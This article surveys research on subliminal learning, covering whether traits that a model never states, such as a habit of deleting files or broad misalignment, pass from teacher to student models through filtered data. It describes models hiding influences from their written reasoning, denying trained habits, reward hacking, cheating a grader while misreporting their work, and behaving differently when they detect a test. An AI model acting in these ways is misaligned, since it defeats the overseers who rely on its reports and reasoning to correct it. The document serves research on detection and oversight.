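# Non-verbalised traits in language models: whether behaviours a model never states pass from teacher to student

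## What a non-verbalised trait is

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In distillation, developers train one such model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is an efficient way to pass on useful skills, but it can also pass on traits that have no visible connection with the training text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name. Some of these traits are preferences that a model will state when asked, but others, called non-verbalised traits, show only in what the model does.

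Two students show the difference between a verbalised trait and a non-verbalised one. The first learned only from number sequences produced by a teacher instructed to love owls. When someone asks for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" more often than it did before training. The second, from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), learned from short plans for harmless chores, such as reading files and writing reports. Its teacher had a habit of deleting things. When given a suspicious account and a set of tools that includes suspending the account and flagging it for review, this student picks a destructive tool more often than the model it started from. An evaluator can find the owl preference by asking one question a few hundred times, but to find the deletion habit, they have to think of it beforehand, build situations in which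 it could appear, and count how often it does.

### How the experiments work

Nearly all the experiments follow the same steps.

1. The experimenters choose a base model, the model as it stands before anyone adds the trait. Teacher and student usually start from the same one.
2. They give the teacher its trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, did so with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation ("You love cats"). Dang and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples: 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. A third way is a steering vector, a fixed vector that experimenters add to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour.
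3. The teacher produces outputs on tasks unrelated to the trait, for instance number sequences, computer code or answers to everyday requests.
4. A filter removes every output that refers to the trait. For number sequences it can be very strict and let through only digits and separators. Dang and colleagues threw out any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, among them "wipe", "purg" and "trash". What survives is the transfer data.
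5. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the transfer data and becomes the student. If the teacher had a system prompt, the student never receives it.
6. The experimenters test the student on tasks where the trait could show.

The fifth step has two main forms, sampled-token distillation and logit distillation. At each position, a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. In sampled-token distillation, the student sees only the tokens the teacher drew. In logit distillation, it trains on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that in a number sequence the teacher gives "7" a probability of 60%, "4" 30% and "2" 10%, and then draws "7". Sampled-token training minimises −log q(7), where q is the student's probability, so it raises the student's probability for "7" but carries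 no information about the teacher's probabilities for "4" and "2". Logit training typically minimises the sum of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)) over the candidate tokens v, where p is the teacher's probability. This sum is zero only when the student matches all three probabilities.

The choice of training signal can decide whether a trait passes at all. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained two students on text from the teacher that was unrelated to that task. The students differed only in training signal. The teacher's predictions had an R² of 0.92, meaning they accounted for 92% of the variation in the true outputs. The student trained with the teacher's probabilities reached 0.38, and the student trained only on sampled tokens reached 0.00. A null result under sampled-token distillation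 is therefore weak evidence that a trait cannot pass.

Most of these experiments also leave the bulk of the model untouched. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which holds the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For an original weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the update. The rank r is small. With d and k both at 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers in place of nearly 17 million.

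Studies disagree on whether subliminal learning depends on this shortcut. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues report that animal preferences passed weakly or not at all when the rank was very low or very high, and disappeared when all the weights were free to change. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer with all the weights free, so LoRA is not strictly necessary, but their model had 160 million parameters against several billion in the other study. They also measured the probability of the animal's name, whereas Nief and colleagues measured how often the animal appeared in written answers. A shift in the probability can be too small to change that frequency. Neither study tested actions. Dang and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for every student, so it is not known whether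 their behavioural results would hold if all the weights were trained.

### Why a control student is needed

Fine-tuning on any data changes a model somewhat. If a student behaves differently from its base model, it may have picked up the teacher's trait, or the difference may come only from training on a few hundred terse plans. Comparing the student with a control student, trained the same way on data from a teacher without the trait, distinguishes these explanations.

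Sometimes the control shows that training alone has little effect. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skill at counting letters would pass from teacher to student through unrelated answers. They also trained a control student on the base model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts. The control student counted correctly 26.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the base model and 44.1% for the skilled teacher's student.

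In the deletion experiment, by contrast, a control student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first on 16.4% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the base model. No model in the student's ancestry had learned to delete anything. Dang and colleagues attribute the increase to students copying the short plans of fine-tuned teachers, which commit to one action immediately. A measure that scores the first action counts some of these hasty choices as destructive. For a closer control, they trained a teacher on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first on 6.9% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 35.5% for the deleting teacher's student. An effect therefore remains, but a comparison with the base model alone would have overstated it.

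### Three claims that run together

A non-verbalised trait is one that a model shows in its behaviour but does not state. Discussions of such traits often merge three separate claims: the trait is absent from the transfer data, it shows in actions but not in named answers, and the model does not report it when asked.

By definition, subliminal learning passes on a trait that is absent from the transfer data. This applies to a preference for owls as much as to a tendency towards deletion, so absence from the data does not distinguish non-verbalised traits from other traits. The absence can also be partial. In the deletion experiment, the prompts still listed the destructive tools, and the filter ensured only that no plan used one. In logit distillation, the teacher's probabilities can include animal words even when the text contains none. Tang and colleagues found that words related to the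 target animal appeared among their teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untuned model's. When they removed animal names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply, though some remained.

Most experiments on deleting, cheating and acquired skills test whether the trait shows in actions. A simple example is a tendency to favour one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* looked for this tendency in eight models and reports that it passed in seven, with shifts from under 0.2 percentage points to roughly 10. The smallest shifts would make no practical difference, and even a ten-point shift can be detected only by tallying many answers. Tests that rely on the student naming something also have limits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher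 loves owls, a student that says "owl" may have acquired the liking or only the concept of an owl.

Neither of the other claims settles whether the model reports the trait when asked. A student that deletes files might describe itself as cautious, or it might readily admit the habit. Dang and colleagues measured the habit by counting actions, which is consistent with either. Finding out would require asking the student many times, in several wordings, and comparing its answers with its behaviour. Until someone does this, "non-verbalised" describes only where the experimenters saw the trait, not whether the model would admit to it.

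### A working term with a blurred edge

Researchers have not settled on a name for these traits. The nearest established term is "unverbalized biases", from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). These are factors that sway a model's decisions but do not appear as a justification in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A factor must meet two conditions, which are measured separately. Changing it in otherwise identical cases must flip decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other. The model must also cite it as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases, a threshold the paper sets. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

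Their term is narrower in one respect, since it covers only reasons missing from the account of a particular decision, whereas a non-verbalised trait can be any habit of behaviour. Non-mention is also a matter of degree, because a model that mentions a factor one time in eight has not kept silent about it. Any threshold, including theirs, is therefore a convention.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is a borderline case. A model can only agree by writing something, but a sycophantic model seldom states that it will endorse whatever it hears, and a single "yes" isn't enough to reveal the habit. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, therefore measures sycophancy by comparing how often a model agrees with false claims and with true ones. Sycophancy counts as non-verbalised by the definition above, because the evidence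 for it is a pattern across many replies. A narrower definition that covered only physical or digital actions would exclude it.

Such traits also appear where no experimenter planted them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* discusses negative emotion and confusion about the date in versions of the company's Gemini model, and reports that filtering these behaviours out of the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers consider seven hypotheses for the failure, so it would be premature to attribute it to subliminal learning.

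### The transfer fraction

A ten-point rise means one thing if the teacher shows the trait 15% of the time and another if the teacher always shows it. The transfer fraction allows for this by expressing the student's gain as a share of the teacher's:

transfer fraction = (student − baseline) ÷ (teacher − baseline)

In a hypothetical example, the baseline model shows a trait on 10% of test tasks, the teacher on 90% and the student on 50%. The student has gained 40 percentage points and the teacher 80, so the fraction of the trait that passed is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. A fraction of 0 means none of the trait passed, and 1 means the student shows it as often as the teacher. A negative fraction means the student moved in the opposite direction from the teacher.

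The fraction depends on the baseline. If a control student in the same example scored 20% and replaced the base model as the baseline, the fraction would drop to 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used separate baselines for the student and the teacher. They subtracted the control student's score from the student's, and the unaltered teacher's score from the altered teacher's. They had steered teachers away from refusing harmful requests, trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless requests, and counted unsafe replies to 100 test prompts.

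Their results also show that the ratio is unreliable when the teacher has barely changed. In the mildest setting for the model Qwen2.5, the teacher's unsafe replies rose from 4 to 5, and the student gave 7 against the control's 6. The resulting ratio of 1.00 suggests complete transfer, but each pair differs by only one reply. For Llama-2, a somewhat stronger setting gave −0.08 because the student produced 1 unsafe reply and the control 2. König and colleagues treat both values as noise. Under the strongest steering, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave 92 unsafe replies and its student 60, so the ratio of 0.61 reflects a real difference.

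The fraction also misleads when teacher and student were tested on different tasks. Dang and colleagues checked their teacher's deletion habit on tasks that called for deletion, where they aimed for a rate of 80 to 100%, but tested the student on tasks where deletion was merely possible. The teacher might score much lower on those tasks, so the two rates can't be usefully divided. Their experiment with shell commands does allow the calculation. The trait was a preference for chmod, a command that changes file permissions, over other commands that would also work. The teacher chose chmod first on 100% of the tasks, the base model on 5% and the student on 30%, so the fraction is (30 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 0.26. That figure is rough because the test had only 20 tasks.

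Finally, measuring how often a student shows one trait can miss changes in similar traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences, comparing each teacher's colour with every colour a student might name, and found strong transfer within clusters of similar colours. A student could shift towards a shade close to its teacher's and still score near zero on the teacher's own colour. Nobody has shown that actions transfer in the same way, but if they do, a test that counts only file deletions would miss a student that had started overwriting files.

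## Whether models report their own traits, and why oversight depends on it

Testing a student's actions takes time, and testers have to think of a habit before they can test for it. People who oversee language models therefore also rely on reading the training data, asking the model about itself, and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. These checks take less effort because a single one can cover many habits. Asking "Do you have any unusual tendencies?" can reveal that a model deletes files, overwrites them, or has a habit nobody has thought of, provided it answers accurately.

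### What the checks would find

If the filter worked, reading the training data reveals neither the owl preference nor the deletion habit. Cloud and colleagues found that even misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour, passed through number sequences after they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Statistical methods can reveal more than reading does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports recovering the approximate wording of a teacher's prompt from the teacher's outputs, even when those outputs barely changed the student.

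Asking a student about its trait tests the owl preference directly, but not the habit of deleting suspicious accounts. When the owl student answers "What is your favourite animal?", it both describes and shows its preference, because the preference consists in giving that answer. The other student's answer to "Would you delete a suspicious account?" is only a prediction about its actions, and may be wrong. The question will miss the habit if training changed what the student does without changing how it describes itself, or if someone has trained it to deny the habit.

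An overseer who read the student's reasoning would discover the deletion habit if the student wrote that it prefers to delete things. But the student might write nothing before acting, or it might write that the account is a security risk, which is an equally good reason to suspend the account. The students in the deletion experiment had learned from terse plans, so an overseer would have little reasoning to read.

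A non-verbalised trait therefore escapes all the checks only if the data carry no visible trace of it, the model's self-description does not match its behaviour, and its reasoning omits what drives its actions. Subliminal learning guarantees only the first condition. The other two depend on the model, and experiments on them have produced conflicting results.

### Models that describe what they have learned

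Some models can describe a habit they learned only from examples, an ability researchers call behavioural self-awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits the finding to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models on insecure computer code without any text describing it as insecure. They found that the models could then state that their code was insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with three habits. They trained one model to choose risky lotteries over safe ones, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word that it could not use itself. They then asked each model about its habit, for example by having it rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. The risk-taking model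 described itself correctly in all its answers, the coding model in 85%, and the game-playing model in 66% when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". These results came from the smallest possible LoRA, which has rank 1 and is applied to a single layer.

Many of the questions were easy to get right without any self-knowledge. One, to be answered in a single word, was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" If training had only made the idea of risk more prominent, the model would answer "risk" even if it could not predict its own choices. The ability to report a habit was also specific to that habit. When Bozoukov and colleagues took the change in activations that made a model report its risk-taking and applied it to the coding questions, at most 22% of the answers were correct. Accurate reports about lotteries therefore don't show that the same model would report a habit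 of deleting files.

A prominent word less easily explains self-ratings that vary with how strongly a model shows a trait. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves. Some ratings were indirect, in that the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank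 correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

Models can also report finer details of how they decide. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes a 2025 experiment in which models chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much weight they gave each one. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. The review also discusses how a model could succeed at such tasks without observing its own internal workings, by working out the answer it would give and describing that. This might work for a single choice, but it would be harder for a habit that appears only after a long series of actions, such as reading files, calling tools and finding a suspicious account.

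### Where reports and behaviour part

The correlation that Vaugrante and colleagues found between self-rated and measured harmfulness comes partly from the large difference between models before and after misalignment. It is weaker among the models they tried to correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia-trained models averaged 0.71 for measured harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62. Corrective training lowered their self-rating to 0.14 but their measured harmfulness only to 0.43, a gap that came mainly from the two smaller models. An overseer who relied on the self-rating would have concluded that the corrective training had largely worked.

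A model's self-description can also lag behind its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict how readily they agree with statements improved their predictions, but also changed how readily they agreed. The Llama model changed most, and its predictions afterwards partly matched its behaviour before the fine-tuning. A student could have the same problem, since distillation changes its behaviour without giving it new information about itself.

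*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on what a misaligned copy had written about itself. The new copies became misaligned too, but mostly in what they did as agents and much less in what they said. Self-descriptions from an unaltered GPT-4.1 had no such effect. This is close to the pattern that would worry an overseer, although the training text was about the misaligned model and may have carried visible signs of its misalignment. The experiment also counted misaligned statements, which are different from a model's answers when asked whether it is misaligned.

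How often a model correctly reports its own traits depends heavily on what the questioner already knows. Bozoukov and colleagues asked the coding model about the security of its code. An overseer with no particular habit in mind can only ask an open question, and models then report correctly much less often. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models known habits and asked them in general terms to describe anything unusual about their behaviour. Qwen3 models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, named the habit less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The habits and models differed from those of Bozoukov and colleagues, so the wording of the questions may not fully explain the difference in results.

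With rates this low, a denial is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a student has a hidden habit. Suppose also that a model with the habit admits it in one answer out of ten, and that a model without it never claims to have it. One denial lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. Twenty denials would lower it to 11% if the answers were independent, but a model may deny the habit every time. Shenoy and colleagues describe two models that never named their habit under direct questioning or deliberate attempts to extract it. An admission is far more useful, because the auditor then knows what to test.

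Training can make models admit their traits more often. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model to have hundreds of different known habits. They then trained a single LoRA, the introspection adapter, which can be attached to any of the copies and makes it state its own habit when asked. The adapter raised the rate of correct descriptions for habits it had not been trained on to 38% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77% in the largest. It also worked to some extent on models trained not to admit their habits. One such model had learned 52 ways of exploiting the scoring system used in its training. Over 100 questions, it admitted 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated that its aim was to score well.

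The adapter also produces false reports. It described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that had been trained to underperform, but also in 16% of answers from models that had not. An overseer would have to confirm each report with a behavioural test.

### No one has asked the student

None of these models both acquired its habit subliminally and was asked about it. In most of the self-awareness experiments, the training examples displayed the habit. The coding model, for example, was trained on thousands of lines of insecure code, whereas the student in the deletion experiment was trained on data containing no deletions. No published study appears to have asked a student like this whether it has its teacher's habit, so it remains untested whether such habits are non-verbalised in the strictest sense.

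In subliminal learning studies, researchers question the students only about stated preferences. Blank and colleagues, for example, asked 50 questions about favourites. The answers don't show whether a student could describe a habit that appears only in its actions.

There is some reason to expect that a student could report a habit it acquired from its teacher. Bozoukov and colleagues obtained accurate self-reports without using the fine-tuned weights. They took the main direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations and added it to the original model as a steering vector. The model's answers were then correct 100% of the time for risk-taking and 76% for insecure code, close to the rates after fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found that students acquire a teacher's preference by learning a similar vector. If a habit of deletion also passes in this way, the ability to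 report it might pass too. But the two findings may not combine, because the vectors in the self-report experiment came from models trained on examples of the behaviour, while those in the study by Blank and colleagues came from prompted preferences.

A "yes" from the student would also need careful interpretation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compared students of a teacher instructed to love cats with students of one instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the cat-lover's students named a cat in 42% of their answers and the cat-hater's students in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Most of the cat-hater's students had thus picked up the topic of cats but reported the wrong attitude towards them. For the colour crimson, by contrast, the hater's students named it as a favourite in only 3% of their answers, compared with 65% for the lover's students.

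A student that says "I delete files" might likewise have picked up only the topic of deletion. Experimenters could test this by training another student on data from a teacher that takes care never to delete anything. If that student also says it deletes files, the answer is not a report of its behaviour.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Most evidence on written reasoning comes from experiments with hints. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours that answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the model reports this influence in its chain of thought.

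*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models in this way, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints about what the user believed were among those the models acknowledged least, at 53.9%, which matters for detecting sycophancy. The exact figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

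An overseer who sees only a model's final answers would miss most of the influences on it. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of these influences in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it concerns.

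An earlier study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose design Young follows, found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to an acquired habit, in which reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for the outcomes of its answers) taught models to exploit hints. These models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. The rates for ordinary hints may overstate how often a student's reasoning would reveal a trait acquired from its teacher, because a model can quote a hint from its prompt, while the trait is stored only in its weights.

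Models also fail to mention influences that no experimenter planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary prompts showed systematic biases they did not mention. Even reasoning models did this, though less often. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. QwQ-32B invited candidates with better Spanish to interview 4 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones, and seldom gave Spanish as a reason. The other six models did cite it. So one model's failure to mention an influence does not mean that models in general cannot state it.

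*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint experiments set the wrong standard, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a model might reconsider a question because of a hint and then write down the argument that led to its answer. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but it is less help to an overseer, who needs to know what would have changed the decision. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's debt without revealing that the applicant's religion changed the decision.

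Newer models may be able to control what their reasoning reveals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These abilities don't show that the model habitually conceals anything, but they make it less reassuring when its reasoning shows no sign of a problem.

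### Detection without the model's testimony

Researchers can find a trait that a model does not state, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the Spanish bias. Their method did not require anyone to suspect the bias beforehand. A second language model read 30 of the task inputs and proposed factors that might sway a decision. The system then varied each factor and counted how many decisions changed, so it did not rely on the tested model's own explanations. Something similar might work for students, with a language model proposing habits and building situations in which each could appear. But it would find only the habits that the language model proposed, and changing a single detail is harder in a long task with tools than in a loan application.

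Overseers can also examine the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a "weight lens", a method for finding which words are made more likely by the changes that training made to a student's weights. It identified the trait of nearly every student, including colours that never appeared in the images the students helped to generate. All these traits were things with names, such as animals, colours and art styles. It is unknown whether a tendency to choose destructive tools would show up as a word.

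An overseer with access to a model's internals can detect things the model does not state. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it believed it was being tested. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports clear signs in 7.6% of the model's turns in conversation. In 6.5% of turns, the signs appeared only in the activations, so someone reading the text would have missed about six cases in seven. However, a belief about the present situation differs from a lasting habit, and Anthropic knew what it was looking for.

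The same measurements show a weakness in behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

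An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The results are tentative and cover a single task, but they imply that a model that rarely misbehaves in a recognisable test may misbehave more often elsewhere.

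The experiment also showed the value of checking a model's account against its work. On first reading Fable 5.2's explanations, peralice suspected that the automatic grader had wrongly marked honest solutions as cheating. The code showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the solutions differed slightly from the ones the model had described.

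## The baseline: a stated preference passed on through numbers

Behaviours that a model never states are hard to measure, so it helps to start with a trait that is easier to measure. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a teacher model with a stated preference for owls. Nature published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on many models.

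### The owl experiment

The teacher was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), who reused the original code, give this wording in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The experimenters showed the teacher a few random numbers and asked it to continue the list with up to ten more. In the replication, each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, and its student trained on 10,000 of those that passed the numbers-only filter. A control student trained on lists from the same model without the system prompt.

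Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. With the control student as the baseline, the transfer fraction would be about 0.55 if the teacher always named its favourite, and higher if the teacher sometimes named something else.

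Cloud and colleagues then checked whether the filter had missed any sign of the trait. They read many examples and found none. Language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the trait. A model that was given the data as examples in its prompt, but not trained on it, could not reliably detect the trait either.

### Code, reasoning and a misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues also had teachers write computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and traits passed through both. These versions are closer to how developers use distillation, but they are harder to filter. A list of numbers has little room for a reference to owls, but a filter could overlook hints of a trait in a page of reasoning.

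In another version, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its misalignment passed to students through maths solutions as well as through the filtered number lists described earlier. The experimenters kept only solutions with correct answers and harmless reasoning, but students trained on them still gave harmful answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

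Misalignment is closer to a non-verbalised trait than a love of owls is, because the student doesn't state it in any single answer and evaluators have to rate many replies. But the evidence came from what the student wrote, not from what it did with tools. Cloud and colleagues describe their traits as simplistic and call for research on more complex ones.

The preference usually did not pass between teachers and students with different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed its preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. Most pairs of different GPT models failed too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably both came from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of a model's training). These failures suggest that the association between the numbers and owls exists only inside a particular model and closely related models, because any capable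 model should have been able to learn a general association.

### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher is then trained. If the student takes a small enough step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs, it does not move away from the teacher. In Scientific American, Cloud says more loosely that students trained to resemble a teacher in one way tend to become similar in other ways.

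Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ_T the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let z(θ) be the outputs that a model with weights θ gives for some set of inputs. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small Δ_T, the difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's is

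z(θ₀ + Δ_T) − z(θ₀) ≈ J · Δ_T

If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is a small positive step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. A similar argument works when the student matches probabilities instead of raw outputs. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step towards some goal, the student's step also moves the student towards that goal, or at least not away from it.

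The formula has no term for the subject of the data or the trait. J could describe how a model continues lists of numbers or how it reacts to random noise, and Δ_T could represent a love of owls or a habit of deleting files. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that only stated preferences can pass from teacher to student.

It also doesn't establish how large the effect will be. Imagine a model with two weights and one output, where J = (1, 2). Training moves the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged, so the output changes by 0.3. The student's step is then proportional to (0.3, 0.6). It moves the first weight in the right direction, but it moves the second twice as far, although the teacher's didn't move. The cosine between the teacher's and student's changes is about 0.45; it would be 1 if they pointed the same way. If J were (0, 2), the teacher's training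 would leave the output unchanged and the student would learn nothing.

Zhang and Chen found real cases near both ends of this range. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started with the teacher's weights from before this change and trained only on the teacher's outputs for digits. In convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, essentially none of the confusion passed to the student. In a small fully connected network, the student made the error 41% as often as the teacher.

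The owl experiment does not quite fit the theorem. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the base model, so Δ_T is zero. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector, which may help close this gap. The theorem also assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs. A single sampled token can push the student away from the teacher, for example when the teacher draws a token that its trait makes less likely. These pushes average out over many draws, but a filter that discards some of them can disturb the average.

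### From one step to a full training run

A real student takes thousands of steps, and the theorem covers only the first. After that, the student's weights are no longer θ₀, so J is different. Later steps could move the student closer to the teacher, cancel each other out or move it further away.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over a full training run. They used a small network that Cloud and colleagues had introduced to show that the effect is not specific to language. The network classifies handwritten digits and has ten outputs, one for each digit, plus a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it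 never sees a digit or trains on the digit outputs.

Across 100 runs, the students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of the steps.

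To test whether this small overlap caused the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from every training step where it was positive. The student's accuracy at recognising digits fell to 10%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. A small, persistent bias can therefore account for the whole effect, at least in a small network that trains on the teacher's full outputs. Kitkana and Arora needed to know the trait in advance to remove the bias, because they had to calculate which direction improved digit recognition.

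Changing the teacher more does not always increase transfer. In a similar digit experiment, Zhang and Chen found that student accuracy first rose as they moved the teacher further from the starting point, because the teacher's outputs became more distinctive. Accuracy fell beyond a certain distance because many different weight changes could then reproduce the teacher's outputs, so the student could match them without moving in the teacher's direction.

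### Where in the numbers the signal lies

Transfer is less surprising when the student sees the teacher's probabilities, which can reveal small changes at every position. But the owl student saw only the numbers the teacher sampled. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced its trait to what they call divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher continuing the same list might choose the same digit at most positions, but at one position the first would write 4 and the second 7. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded such positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

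*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar concentration with a different measure. It compares each token's probability under prompts that express the preference with its probability under neutral prompts, across about 7,300 outputs from an owl-loving Qwen teacher. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of an output's total difference. The figure was 71% for a teacher that gave malicious responses. These percentages are less striking if the outputs are short, because five tokens are then a larger share of the text.

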